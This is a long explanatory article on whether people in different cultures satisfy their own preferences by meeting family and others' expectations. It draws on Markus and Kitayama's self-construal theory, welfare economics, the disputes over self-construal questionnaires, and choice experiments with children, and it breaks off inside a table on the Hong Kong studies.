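# Culture and whether acting on others' expectations satisfies personal preference

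## What does it mean to satisfy your own preference by meeting someone else's expectation?

A student who likes music more than medicine may still study medicine because their family expects it. People everywhere defer to others about careers, marriages and where to live, but they may understand doing so differently in different cultures. In *Culture and the Self*, the best-known account of this difference, the social psychologists Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that people in Japan and other Asian cultures, and also in African, Latin American and many southern European ones, tend to see themselves as connected to others, whereas Americans and many Western Europeans tend to see themselves as separate individuals with their own inner attributes. If they are right, studying medicine could be a sacrifice for one student and much closer to getting what they want for another.

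The question also matters to economists, who usually judge whether people are well off by what they choose, and to engineers who train AI systems to infer what people value from their choices and ratings. Both methods depend on choices being good evidence of the chooser's own values, which is hard to judge in the medical student's case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which a person judges one option better or worse than others. A person has a preference whether or not they ever act on it. They make a choice when they select one option among several, for whatever reason. An expectation is what particular other people, or a community, want or require a person to do.

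A person satisfies a preference by getting the option they rank higher. This is different from feeling satisfied, since people can get what they wanted and still be disappointed. Whether a choice satisfies a preference also depends on how one describes the options. The student ranks music above medicine as a subject, but might rank medicine with the family pleased either above or below music with the family hurt.

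### Four readings of the student's choice

On the simplest reading, the student is complying under pressure, meeting the expectation to avoid a penalty while preferring to do otherwise. The parents might withhold money or be cold at family dinners for years. Without that penalty, the student would gladly be studying music.

But the student might have a relational preference, meaning a preference for meeting another person's expectation. Meeting it would then make the student better off by their own standards. Such a student still finds music the more attractive subject, but wants even more to make their parents proud. Someone who gives up a concert to sit with a sick friend is in much the same position, and few people would say that the friend had overridden that person's preferences.

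It is also possible to have a preference and not treat the choice as an occasion to express it, a case of a weak preference-choice link. Markus and Kitayama have a homely example. An American host asks his friend Tom what he wants in his sandwich, and Tom says turkey. Both assume that Tom has a right, perhaps even a duty, to make a choice that reflects his tastes. Put the same question to Tomio, a visitor from Japan, and the likely response is a moment of bewilderment and "I don't know". As Tomio sees it, a host ought to work out what the guest would like and offer it, and the guest ought to accept gracefully and be ready to return the favour. Things would go better if the host had already made a turkey sandwich, remembering that Tomio had mentioned liking turkey the week before. Tomio would then get what he prefers without choosing anything. (Markus and Kitayama made the scene up to explain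 an idea, so it is no evidence of how often such things happen.)

When the link is weak, whether the student's preference is satisfied depends on other people. An attentive host will satisfy it, but with a family that has never noticed the music or thinks it irrelevant, the student ends up with the lower-ranked option even though nobody applied any pressure.

In a 1977 passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction between sympathy, where concern for others directly affects your own welfare, and commitment, where it does not but you act anyway. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse off, but think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. A student who would feel their parents' disappointment as their own has something like sympathy,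 and so plausibly a relational preference. A student who would feel little either way, and studies medicine because a child owes it to the family, acts from commitment. This second case fits best under the weak preference-choice link, because the student never saw the decision as about their own tastes.

So far, the student's liking for music could be described without mentioning the family. But on the constitutive view, some people's values cannot be specified apart from their roles and relationships. Asking such a person what they would want if they were not their parents' child is a bit like asking how a bishop should move when nobody is playing chess. The question has no answer, so there is no separate private preference for the expectation to satisfy or override.

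### Two students who choose alike

Compliance under pressure and a relational preference can look identical from outside, but they differ in whether the expectation leaves the student better off. In an invented example, Ana and Ben both value music at 6 and medicine at 4 before considering their families' expectations, and both families expect medicine. Ana gains 3 from meeting the expectation. Ben gains nothing from meeting it but would lose 3 by defying it. Both students therefore choose medicine.

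| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, with the expectation | 7 | 4 |
| Music, with the expectation | 6 | 3 |
| Medicine, without it | 4 | 4 |
| Music, without it | 6 | 6 |
| Effect on the student if the expectation disappears | −1 | +2 |

Both choose medicine, each by a margin of 1, and both switch to music if their families stop minding. Ben rises from 4 to 6 when he switches, so the expectation had kept him from what he wanted. Ana drops from 7 to 6, so she is worse off even though she is now studying the subject she likes better. Someone who saw only their choices might well conclude, wrongly in Ana's case, that the expectation had kept both of them from what they wanted.

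The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a student gains *g* by meeting the expectation and would lose *c* by defying it. Medicine starts 2 behind, so the student chooses it whenever *g* + *c* is more than 2, but is better off for having the expectation only if *g* alone is more than 2. An observer who sees the choice can infer something about the sum, but not how much of it is *g* and how much is *c*. Most real students presumably have some of each. A student with *g* = 1 and *c* = 2 would also choose medicine, and would gain 1 if the family dropped the expectation.

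Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, make the general point that choices alone can never reveal which situation leaves a person better off, even with unlimited data and a perfectly rational chooser. Choices show how someone ranks the options within a situation, but comparing situations requires other information. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, give the algebra. Let U(X, x) be a person's utility from picking option x out of the set X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends on the set but not on the pick gives a new function, U(X, x) + W(X). It ranks the options within each set as U does, so it predicts the same behaviour, but different choices of W can produce any comparison between one set and another. Ana and Ben are an example if the family's expectation counts as part of X. With the expectation in place, Ben's value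 for each of the two options is 3 lower than Ana's, and without it their values are the same.

Any verdict about welfare needs some assumption that choices cannot confirm, but Kőszegi and Rabin do not conclude that economists should stop using choices. They think the assumption is often harmless. One of their examples is the assumption that people are not secretly happier when a painful death is their only option. Where the assumption is doubtful, they would add other data, such as measures of happiness. Choices made to meet a family's expectation look like one of the doubtful cases.

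### What would tell them apart

One could let Ana and Ben choose without their families ever finding out. If Ben fears a quarrel, he no longer has a reason to avoid music, so he takes it. If Ana cares about actually doing what her parents hope for, she still takes medicine. But secrecy separates outward consequences from inward ones, and both benefits and harms can be of either kind. Ben may be avoiding guilt, which he would feel even if nobody knew what he chose. Ana may want to see her mother's happy reaction, and she would lose that if her choice were secret.

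Another test is to find out how much each would pay to keep or abolish the expectation. Ana should be willing to pay up to 1 to keep it, and Ben up to 2 to be rid of it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran a similar test in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sending fund-raisers to 7,668 households around Chicago. Some households had no warning, some got a flyer the day before giving the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. When warned, people who like to give should try to be home, while those who give because they dislike saying no should try to be out.

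The plain flyer cut the share of households opening the door by 9% and left giving unchanged. The flyer with the opt-out box cut door-opening by 23%, and giving fell by 28% for a local children's hospital and 40% for an out-of-state charity, with the drop coming from gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, so the people who stayed away were probably not eager donors who happened to be busy. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model to these data and a companion experiment. They estimated that refusing the hospital's fund-raiser in person cost people the equivalent of about $3.80, and that half of the donors would rather have avoided the request. The households therefore included both Anas and Bens, with many Bens. A stranger collecting for charity puts much less pressure on people than a parent does, though, and people can't opt out of their family's requests by ticking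 a box.

Willingness to pay to escape an expectation can also mislead. Bernheim and colleagues borrow an example from Kőszegi and Rabin in which Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She hates being responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, so she splits it equally. She would prefer that somebody else take over the decision and give her all the money, but she would turn down an offer to arrange this, because accepting would make her responsible again. If Ben had Norma's conscience, he would pay nothing to abolish his parents' expectation, because asking them to drop it would already feel like letting them down, and the test would wrongly class him as content with it.

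Bernheim and colleagues looked for the problem in an online experiment. Participants divided money with a partner, or had a computer impose a division, and reported the feelings they anticipated from each outcome. Their choices showed how much weight they put on each feeling, so the researchers could compare a division someone chose with the same division imposed by the computer. People were better off with any given division when the computer chose it without revealing the alternative, and the difference was greatest for less equal divisions. It was large enough that a person's choices could suggest they would rather be assigned the fairer split when they would actually prefer to be assigned the less fair one. Asking people only how happy or satisfied they expected to be was not enough, because other feelings also helped to predict their choices. Bernheim and colleagues also found that valuing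 a request by what people do to avoid it typically understated what they got from the chance to share, so DellaVigna's figure of half may be too high.

### The independent and the interdependent self

Ana and Ben could come from the same culture. Markus and Kitayama's theory is about which motives a culture encourages and how people interpret a conflict between a private wish and a relationship.

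"Culture and the Self" begins with anecdotes. An American saying is that the squeaky wheel gets the grease, while a Japanese one is that the nail that stands out gets pounded down. American parents who want a child to eat supper mention starving children in Ethiopia and say the child is lucky to be different from them. Japanese parents are likely to say that the farmer who grew the rice will feel bad if the child doesn't eat it. A small Texas company that wanted to raise productivity told its employees to say "I am beautiful" to the mirror a hundred times before work. A Japanese supermarket in New Jersey had its staff start the day by holding hands and telling each other that they were beautiful.

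People with an independent self see themselves as separate from others and define themselves by inner attributes such as abilities, tastes and opinions. Other people matter to them mostly as a standard of comparison or a source of confirmation. People with an interdependent self see themselves as connected to others and define themselves partly by relationships and roles. They also have tastes and opinions, but regard them as tied to particular situations and as poor guides to action, especially when someone important is involved. Markus and Kitayama think that people everywhere probably have some sense of a private inner life, and they deny that interdependence means that self and other merge.

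When a wish threatens a relationship, people with an independent self see the wish as part of who they are, and they take control by asserting it and changing their circumstances. People with an interdependent self instead control the desires and private feelings that might disturb the relationship. This takes effort, and others respect it as a sign of maturity. In the studies of Japan that Markus and Kitayama draw on, blunt self-assertion comes across as childish. Japanese parents value a child who is *sunao*, meaning openly and willingly cooperative, and do not think that such a child has given up any autonomy. Accordingly, people in Japan fear exclusion, while Americans fear failing to separate from others, for instance by letting them have too much influence.

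Not every Japanese medical student is like Ana. Markus and Kitayama describe two ways in which serving other people's goals can serve one's own. Sometimes the goals of others become so prominent that a person experiences them as personal goals, which is a relational preference. In other cases the goals stay distinct, and each person serves the other's goals, trusting the other to do the same in return. This is closer to a long-running exchange, which helps explain why Markus and Kitayama expect people to be this attentive to family and coworkers but seldom to outsiders. A student in such an exchange might go into medicine expecting the family to support them later, and would have reason to feel cheated if it did not.

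The theory's main prediction about motivation is that people with interdependent selves will work hard for reasons that involve other people. Japanese junior high school students had a motto, "pass with four, fail with five", about how many hours to sleep each night before the entrance exams. Someone with an independent self might work that hard to stand out, but Markus and Kitayama think the Japanese students were partly trying to meet their families' expectations and raise their families' standing. They cite a 1974 study by Yu, which found stronger achievement motivation in people with stronger attachment to family and filial piety, and Yang's distinction between striving to meet one's own standards and striving to meet the expectations of significant others. Motivation that comes from others' expectations ought to fade once the person reaches the goal, and there were anecdotal reports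 of Japanese students losing interest in achievement after getting into the college they wanted. But Ben would also make less effort once his parents got what they wanted, so a loss of motivation can't show whether someone's motive is like his or like Ana's.

For someone with an interdependent self, conforming to people who matter to them can also be a valued end, a way of being responsive to those people, and isn't necessarily a failure to resist pressure. Markus and Kitayama inferred that such a person may conform less than Americans do among strangers who all give a wrong answer, as in the classic laboratory experiments on conformity.

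The evidence available in 1991 was mixed on whether people who meet others' expectations also privately want to do so. Bontempo, Lobel and Triandis asked students in Brazil and the United States how enjoyable it would be to do something costly for another person, such as visiting a friend in hospital. The Americans said they would enjoy it only when their answers were public. The Brazilians said so in private as well, as one would expect of people with a relational preference. Iwao described a daughter who brings home a partner of another race, and asked Japanese and American respondents which reactions would be appropriate. In one reaction, the father thinks he will never allow the marriage but tells the couple he is in favour of it. Among Japanese respondents, 44% rated this the best response and 7% the worst, while among Americans 2% rated it the best and 48% the worst. The father restrains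 himself as the theory predicts, but his private preference does not change.

Markus and Kitayama leave open whether the cultural differences lie mainly in how people express themselves or extend to what they feel, though they suggest that people can sometimes absorb a norm so thoroughly that it shapes the feeling itself. In places they move closer to the constitutive view. They propose that the interdependent self consists of roles and obligations, so people with such a self should be less troubled by saying one thing and privately thinking another. Taken literally, this proposal would make being a daughter more central to the student than loving music. But Markus and Kitayama also describe people with interdependent selves as restraining their own wishes, which they could not do without having such wishes, so the theory only partly supports the constitutive view.

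Markus and Kitayama describe the two selves as general tendencies of whole cultures, not as a way of sorting individuals, and suggest that the American pattern may fit white, middle-class men best. They note that many artists in both countries may call themselves nonconformists. Later researchers have disputed whether questionnaires can measure the two selves. A student's nationality is therefore weak evidence about whether that student resembles Ana or Ben in choosing medicine.

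## Do people in different cultures really have different kinds of self?

Markus and Kitayama's theory implies that Japanese people should, on average, describe themselves as more interdependent and less independent than Americans do. Psychologists who gave questionnaires to people in both countries mostly failed to find this difference. Some concluded that the theory was wrong about Japan, and others that the questionnaires were flawed.

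### Measuring a self

A person's self-construal is how they understand themselves in relation to others. Psychologists usually measure it with an agreement scale, most often one that Theodore Singelis published in 1994. In a common version, people rate 30 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Half describe an independent self, such as "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects". The other half describe an interdependent self, such as "I feel good when I cooperate with others" or "Even when I strongly disagree with group members, I avoid an argument". Each person gets a separate score for each kind of self, and can score high on both or low on both.

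Another method is to have people finish the sentence "I am ..." twenty times. Researchers then count how many answers name inner attributes ("I am curious") and how many name roles or groups ("I am a daughter"). This lets people describe themselves in their own words, but researchers have to decide how to count an answer like "I am a loyal friend", which names both an attribute and a role.

Studies of individualism and collectivism use questionnaires very similar to Singelis's. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) sorted the existing questionnaires into 27 distinct scales. Most individualism scales had items about personal independence and most collectivism scales had items about duty to one's group, but the scales otherwise varied a lot. A typical duty item is "I would help, within my means, if a relative were in financial difficulty." Ana, who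 wants to meet her family's expectation, and Ben, who only wants to avoid the consequences of defying it, could both agree with that. So a high collectivism score doesn't show whether someone is glad to do their duty or resents it.

### The missing difference between Japan and America

Oyserman and colleagues pooled 50 studies comparing Americans or Canadians with people in other countries. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so 0.25 means a quarter of the typical spread of scores within a group. They call differences under 0.4 small and those over 0.7 large. In the table, a positive number means the North Americans scored higher.

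| Compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The theory fits China and Taiwan fairly well. But many of the examples in "Culture and the Self" come from Japan, and people there were only slightly less individualistic than North Americans and, if anything, slightly less collectivistic too. Koreans and North Americans did not reliably differ in collectivism. Within the United States, white Americans were no more individualistic than African Americans or Latinos.

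More recent data look similar. In *Not All Forms of Independence Are Created Equal*, Moza, Lawrie and colleagues (2021) gave the Singelis scale to 736 students in four countries. The Americans averaged 4.91 on independence and the Japanese 4.26, as the theory predicts, but the Americans also scored higher on interdependence, at 4.88 against 4.62. The Romanians scored highest on independence, at 5.08, although Hofstede's country index classes Romania as collectivistic.

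The results also depend heavily on which items a scale contains. In the meta-analysis, North Americans scored 0.49 higher than the Japanese on individualism when the scale had items about being unique, and 0.66 lower when it did not. Koreans scored as more collectivistic than North Americans when the scale had items about close others being part of oneself, and less collectivistic when it had none. Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, saw this sensitivity as a reason to question the two concepts themselves. Levine, Bresnahan and Park (2003), in *Self-Construal Scales Lack Validity*, pooled studies of self-construal and found the evidence for the predicted cultural differences weak, inconsistent or absent. They described the problems with the scales' validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to) as "catastrophic".

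Others blame the theory. Matsumoto (1999), in *Culture and self*, reviewed the studies Markus and Kitayama had cited, along with other literature, and concluded that the evidence severely challenged their account of national differences. He thought Japan might have lost most of its collectivism as its society changed. Takano and Osaka (1999), in *An Unsupported Common View*, reviewed 15 studies comparing Japan with the United States and found that 14 did not support the idea that the Japanese are more collectivistic. The exception was Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees, which scored a country as less individualistic if its employees wanted good physical working conditions.

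Takano and Osaka suspected that the idea had spread through the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their situation. On their account, unusual circumstances between the late nineteenth century and the Second World War put the Japanese under pressure to act collectively, and observers concluded that they were collectivists by nature. If so, the observers made the same mistake as someone who sees Ben choose medicine and assumes he is like Ana.

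The belief is common in Japan too. *Japanese Collectivism*, the opening chapter of *Cultural Stereotype and Its Hazards*, traces its spread to the anthropologist Ruth Benedict's *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), which sold more than 2 million copies in Japanese translation. This makes the questionnaire results odder, since people who think their nation is collectivistic might be expected to rate themselves that way. But a person can believe that the Japanese are collectivists and also see themselves as about as collectivistic as other Japanese people.

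### Compared with whom?

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, argued that people in every country fill in agreement scales by comparing themselves with their compatriots. In their example, a man of 5'9" will probably feel tall in a country where men average 5'8", and a man of 5'11" will feel short where they average 6'0". If both rated how tall they are, the shorter man would get the higher score. Similarly, a Japanese student who consults her parents about most things might rate herself as rather independent because her friends consult theirs about everything.

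Heine and colleagues asked 14 academics who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists, whether each of 23 Singelis items was more typical of the Japanese or of North Americans. Their answers supported the theory on balance for every item, and on 16 items nobody took the opposite view.

Heine and colleagues then had 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada fill in the scale three times. With the usual wording, the Canadians scored as more independent than the Japanese but no less interdependent. When participants compared themselves with members of the other culture, the Canadians scored as clearly more independent and less interdependent, as expected. When they compared themselves with people from home, the Canadians scored as more interdependent than the Japanese.

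The participants may just have shared the stereotype about Japan. To avoid this problem, Heine and colleagues compared groups living in the same country, who presumably judged themselves against similar people, and didn't mention any comparison to them. European Canadians scored as more independent and less interdependent than Asian Canadians. Japanese students who had spent time in a Western country also scored as more independent and less interdependent than those who had not. But the Canadians as a whole scored higher than the Japanese on both independence and interdependence.

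This is good evidence that comparisons between countries hide a difference, but weaker evidence that the difference is large. Ethnic background or time abroad explained at most about 4% of the variation in scores. Japanese students who were already independent may have been more likely to go abroad, and "Asian Canadian" covers many people with no connection to Japan. The argument also doesn't apply to experiments where nobody rates themselves. Two early experiments on conformity found no substantial difference between Japan and the United States, and in two experiments on cooperation, the Japanese students behaved more individualistically than the Americans.

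The dispute continued two decades later. Takano and Osaka (2018) reviewed newer studies and again found that most did not support the common view of Japan. Replying to four commentaries, they wrote that all four shared this judgement. That is hard to reconcile with Hamamura and Takemura (2018), who called the conclusion "misguided" and criticised the review's method in *Common view by whom?*. In *The “common view” and the “cultural binary”*, Vignoles (2018) agreed that the common view lacked evidence, but thought that correcting the picture of two countries would do little good if psychologists kept dividing the whole world into Western individualists and Eastern collectivists.

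### Habits and practices

Some defenders of the theory think questionnaires are a poor way to test it. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues (2022), in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West*, argue that culture consists of practices and shared meanings, and that people who take part in them every day pick up habits of attention, emotion and motivation they can't describe accurately. Individuals' scores on the Singelis scale are largely unrelated to their results on tasks that measure these habits. The difference between East Asians and Westerners does appear on the tasks. For instance, East Asians pay more attention to the context of what they are looking at and are less inclined to explain someone's behaviour by that person's character.

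This preserves the claim that cultures differ, but makes it less clear what it means for an individual to have an interdependent self. A person could have typically East Asian habits of attention and still describe themselves as independent. Noticing the background of a picture is also poor evidence that someone wants to please their parents.

Practices can also affect what people do without changing how they see themselves. Where parents pay for university and depend on their children in old age, students have good reason to listen to them whatever kind of self they have. How people describe themselves can also vary with the setting. University students in Hong Kong who completed the Singelis scale in English scored as more independent than those who completed it in Chinese.

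### More than two kinds of self

In *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) replaced the two kinds of self with seven separate dimensions. Each covers one area of life and runs from independent to interdependent.

| Area of life | Independent end | Interdependent end |
|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different | Being similar |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-contained | Connected to others |
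| Making decisions | Self-directed | Open to influence |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliant | Dependent on others |
| Moving between situations | Consistent | Variable |
| Communicating | Expressing oneself | Keeping harmony |
| Conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others |

When researchers used the questionnaire in over 30 countries, the seven dimensions did not combine into a single one running from independence to interdependence. A medical student could therefore be interdependent in following their parents' career advice, but independent in arguing with them at dinner and paying their own rent. The Singelis scale would average these differences away and rate the student as moderately independent and moderately interdependent.

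Vignoles and colleagues found that cultures emphasise different mixtures of independence and interdependence, depending on their individualism, economic development and religious heritage. Participants were still rating themselves, so they may have been comparing themselves with their compatriots. Moza and colleagues used the same model with American and Romanian students and found that different forms of independence went with higher self-esteem in each country. They suggest that people feel good about being independent when they do it in a way their culture approves of. If so, being independent is sometimes a way of meeting other people's expectations.

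The psychologist Kuo-Shu Yang had already divided the interdependent side of the Chinese self into three parts, as Sun (2017) explains in *An Examination of the Four-Part Theory of the Chinese Self*. These three social selves, which exist alongside the individual one, concern relationships with particular people, membership of a family or other group, and the opinion of people in general, as in "I wonder what others would think". A student might choose medicine to please their mother, to bring honour to the family or to keep the neighbours from talking, and could easily want the first while merely putting up with the third. Sun's experiments indicated that the three selves could be triggered separately, and that the one concerned with the opinion of people in general was the most important. A collectivism scale that combines them would not show which one a student cared about.

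### Four forms of interdependence

Kitayama and colleagues keep the contrast between an independent West and an interdependent rest of the world, but describe four regional forms of interdependence.

In East Asia, people maintain relationships mainly by avoiding conflict. They restrain strong emotions and play down their own merits. Kitayama and colleagues trace this to rice farming, which required settled and tightly organised communities.

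In Arab societies, people are much more assertive, because a strong and resourceful person can protect their family or tribe. Kitayama and colleagues connect this to nomadic life in the desert, where nobody survived without a group. In an experiment by San Martin and colleagues, participants listed ways they were either similar to or different from their family and friends. Westerners described themselves more favourably after listing differences, whereas Arabs did so after listing similarities.

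People in Latin America show emotion openly to create warmth and fit in with others. Salvador and colleagues asked people how strongly they would express various emotions. Chileans, Colombians and Mexicans reported more expression overall than European Americans, and the Japanese reported the least. But the Latin Americans, like the Japanese, favoured emotions that connect people, such as closeness and guilt, over emotions that set them apart, such as pride and anger, while European Americans did the reverse.

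People in South Asia often argue. The region lay between several civilisations, and its traders and philosophers had a lot to negotiate and dispute. Debating is the most popular extracurricular activity among students in India and Pakistan. Kitayama and colleagues cite evidence that Indians tend to keep other people's needs in mind when trying to influence them, and that Indians adjust readily to the wishes of people in authority. They admit that the psychological evidence for this form of self is incomplete.

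If they are right, the older scales misclassify many people. An Indian who argues with relatives out of concern for them would disagree with Singelis's item about avoiding arguments, and so score lower on interdependence. But if modesty and boasting, or silence and argument, can all count as interdependence, the theory becomes very hard to refute. San Martin's experiment is valuable because its result could have contradicted the theory, if Arabs had praised themselves more after thinking about their differences from others, as Westerners did.

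The case for Latin America is weaker. Krys and colleagues (2022) concluded that Latin Americans are at least as independent as Westerners, since they see themselves as unique and consistent. Kitayama and colleagues reply that such behaviour can serve relationships, and that the conclusion was unlikely from the start because Hofstede's survey ranks Latin American countries as strongly collectivistic. But that survey relies on self-reports, which Kitayama and colleagues distrust. Salvador and colleagues' results also came from self-reports.

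### Inferring something from a person's country

If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both places, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen Taiwanese participant would score higher on collectivism than a randomly chosen North American about 77% of the time. For a Chinese participant, the figure is about 68%. A North American would score higher than a Japanese participant on individualism about 57% of the time, and on collectivism close to 50% of the time. These figures are rough, because most of the participants were students and studies of the same country often disagreed. If people do compare themselves with their compatriots, the real differences could be larger.

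A person's country is probably a better guide to the practices around them, such as what families usually ask for and how people show disagreement. On Kitayama and colleagues' account, a Japanese student who says nothing when her parents suggest she study medicine may be avoiding conflict, and an Indian student who argues about it all evening may still intend to do as her parents suggest. Knowing this would help an outsider not mistake the silence for agreement or the argument for refusal.

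## Do some children do better at tasks their mothers choose?

In 1999 the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published two experiments with American schoolchildren. Asian American children did best when their mothers or classmates had made a choice for them, while European American children did best when they had chosen for themselves. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001), in *What Drives Whom?*, called these experiments the strongest evidence to date that choosing for oneself motivates people from interdependent cultures less. (Iyengar was judging her own work.)

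The main problem with questionnaires about the self is that people's answers depend on whom they compare themselves with. The experiments avoid this by counting how many puzzles each child solves.

### What psychologists already knew about choice

Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) pooled the results of many experiments on choice. They note that most Americans believe having choices makes people healthier and happier, and that choosing is a way to define oneself. In the experiments, people given a choice tended to have more intrinsic motivation, meaning that they did an activity for the satisfaction it gave them rather than for an outside reward.

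Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by watching what people do when they think the experiment has paused. *The Role of Individualist and Collectivist Orientations on Self-Determined Motivation* (Rentzelas, 2009) describes how Edward Deci did this in 1971. Participants worked on a puzzle until the experimenter made an excuse and left for eight minutes. They could then continue with the puzzle or do something else, such as read a magazine. Participants whom Deci had paid for working on the puzzle spent less of this free time on it than unpaid participants. Zuckerman and colleagues used a similar method in 1978 and found that people who had chosen between versions of a game played it for longer than people who had been given one.

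Even a choice that has nothing to do with the task itself can make children keener to do it. *To increase engagement, offer less* summarises a 1996 study by Cordova and Lepper in which elementary school children were keener to play mathematics games after choosing the icon that represented them on the board.

Iyengar and Lepper are better known for a separate study, published in 2000, about having too many options. Shoppers at a luxury food store in California could taste either 6 or 24 flavours of jam. The New York Times Book Review's *Indecision-Making* (2010) reports that 30% of those who tasted from the small display bought some, against 3% of those who tasted from the large one. Attempts to reproduce that effect have had mixed results. These results are little evidence against the experiments with children, though they are sometimes used that way, because those experiments varied who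 did the choosing rather than the number of options.

### Word puzzles in San Francisco

For their first experiment, Iyengar and Lepper recruited children aged seven to nine in San Francisco's Japantown. Half were European American. The other half were children of Japanese or Chinese immigrants and spoke their parents' language at home.

An experimenter called Ms Smith showed each child six piles of anagrams and six marker pens. Each pile had its own theme, such as animals, food or San Francisco, and each pen was a different colour. A third of the children picked a pile and a pen for themselves. Ms Smith told another third which ones to use. For the rest, she leafed through some papers and pretended to find instructions from each child's mother. Every child who didn't choose got the same pile and pen as the most recent child who did, so all three groups worked on the same mix of puzzles.

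The European American children solved the most anagrams, and played longest, when they had chosen for themselves. In a talk transcribed on Digitalcast, Iyengar reported that they solved two and a half times as many this way as when Ms Smith or their mothers had chosen. It made no difference which of the two had chosen. Some were visibly embarrassed to hear that anyone had consulted their mothers, and a girl named Mary asked, "You asked my mother?" The Asian American children did best when they thought their mothers had chosen, less well when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when Ms Smith had chosen.

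This order rules out two explanations. If the Asian American children hadn't cared who chose, they would have done about equally well in all three groups. If they had been brought up to do whatever an adult told them, they would have worked as hard for Ms Smith as for their mothers. Children from both backgrounds disliked having a stranger choose for them. A review in The New York Times Book Review took this as a warning against using such experiments to justify letting officials make people's decisions.

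The design also makes the Asian American children's result harder to explain away than the European American children's. The three groups worked on the same mix of puzzles, but only the free choosers were sure to get the theme they liked best. If the children's tastes were spread evenly over the six piles, a child whose mother had supposedly chosen would get their favourite about one time in six. The European American children may therefore have done better with their own choices partly because those choices suited them, but the Asian American children did better with their mothers' supposed choices even though those usually suited them less well.

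### A mathematics game with someone else's icon

The second experiment used choices so trivial that it hardly mattered whether they suited the child. European American and Asian American fifth-graders played a computer math game with about half a dozen choices that didn't affect the math, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Some children made these choices themselves. Others learned that their classmates had made them, and a third group learned that third-graders at a rival school had made them. As before, the children who didn't choose got the same options that the children who chose for themselves had picked.

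Iyengar and Lepper measured how much the children learned, how engaged they were, whether they sought harder problems and how much they reported liking mathematics. The European American children learned more and were more committed when they had made the trivial choices themselves, and did worse when other children had made them, whether classmates or children from the rival school. The Asian American children were most motivated and learned most when their classmates had chosen. They did less well when they had chosen for themselves, and worst when children from the rival school had chosen.

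The icon itself couldn't have helped the children learn arithmetic, so they must have been responding to who had picked it. The experiment also shows that the effect isn't confined to mothers or even to people in authority. Classmates have little power to punish a child for getting bored with a mathematics game, so fear is a less likely explanation here than in the anagram experiment.

Hernandez and Iyengar explain both results by where people think action comes from. They argue that people from independent cultures see it as coming from the individual, so a choice made by anyone else interferes with it. People from interdependent cultures see it as coming from the group, so a choice made by a member of their own group gives them a chance to fit in and meet their obligations to others. They have no such obligations to a stranger or a rival school. Hernandez and Iyengar mention a similar pattern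 in Christopher Earley's 1993 research, in which Chinese workers performed better and thought themselves more capable when their group was responsible for the work, while American workers did so when they were responsible individually. Earley varied responsibility rather than choice, so his study supports the general idea more than the finding about mothers.

### Children in Hong Kong

If that explanation is right, children in Hong Kong should respond much as the Asian American children did. Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, suspected that a child's response would depend on how close the child felt to the person choosing. They tested this in three studies, none of which included children of European descent.

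Bao and Lam first studied real decisions. Many parents in Hong Kong sign their children up for activities such as piano, ballet or karate. Bao and Lam questioned 56 children in the fourth to sixth grades who were taking optional after-school courses; 33 said they had chosen the course themselves and 23 said their mothers had. The children rated how willing they were to attend, how interesting the course was and how much they liked it, each from 1 to 6. To measure closeness, they also answered 24 questions about how warm or rejecting their mothers were. Motivation averaged 5.09 among children who had chosen for themselves and 4.51 among the others, but this difference was no longer reliable once Bao and Lam took closeness into account. Children who felt distant from their mothers were more motivated if they had chosen the course themselves, but there was no reliable difference among those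 who felt close.

Bao and Lam saw that this could have a very ordinary explanation. A mother who is close to her child may simply know what the child likes, and choose the course the child would have chosen anyway. She would be like the host who remembers that Tomio likes turkey. (The two groups also differed in another way. Girls made up 18 of the 23 children whose mothers had chosen, but only 13 of the 33 who had chosen for themselves.)

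The next study therefore did not involve the real mothers. Fifty-eight fifth-graders rated their closeness to their mothers and, a week later, spent ten minutes searching for words hidden in a grid of 72 Chinese characters. The children in one class chose from three puzzles, about people, animals and places. An experimenter told the other class that she had phoned their mothers, who had picked a puzzle for each of them. In fact, she had not phoned the mothers, and the puzzles matched those the first class had chosen.

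The class that chose for itself liked the puzzles more, averaging 5.00 against 4.32 on the six-point scale. It also found more words, 16.11 against 13.52, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Bao and Lam then repeated the experiment with 48 children in two more classes, replacing the mother with the homeroom teacher, who teaches the class some of its subjects and mentors it. Again the class that chose for itself liked the puzzles more (4.96 against 4.00) and found more words (16.71 against 12.83).

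Closeness changed how much the children's ratings depended on who had chosen. The table shows the advantage of choosing for oneself, with Bao and Lam's estimates converted to approximate points on the six-point scale. "Distant" and "close" mean one standard deviation below and above the average closeness in that study.

| Who else chose | Distant children | Average children | Close children |
|---|---|---|---|
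| Mother, after-school course | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Mother, word puzzle | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
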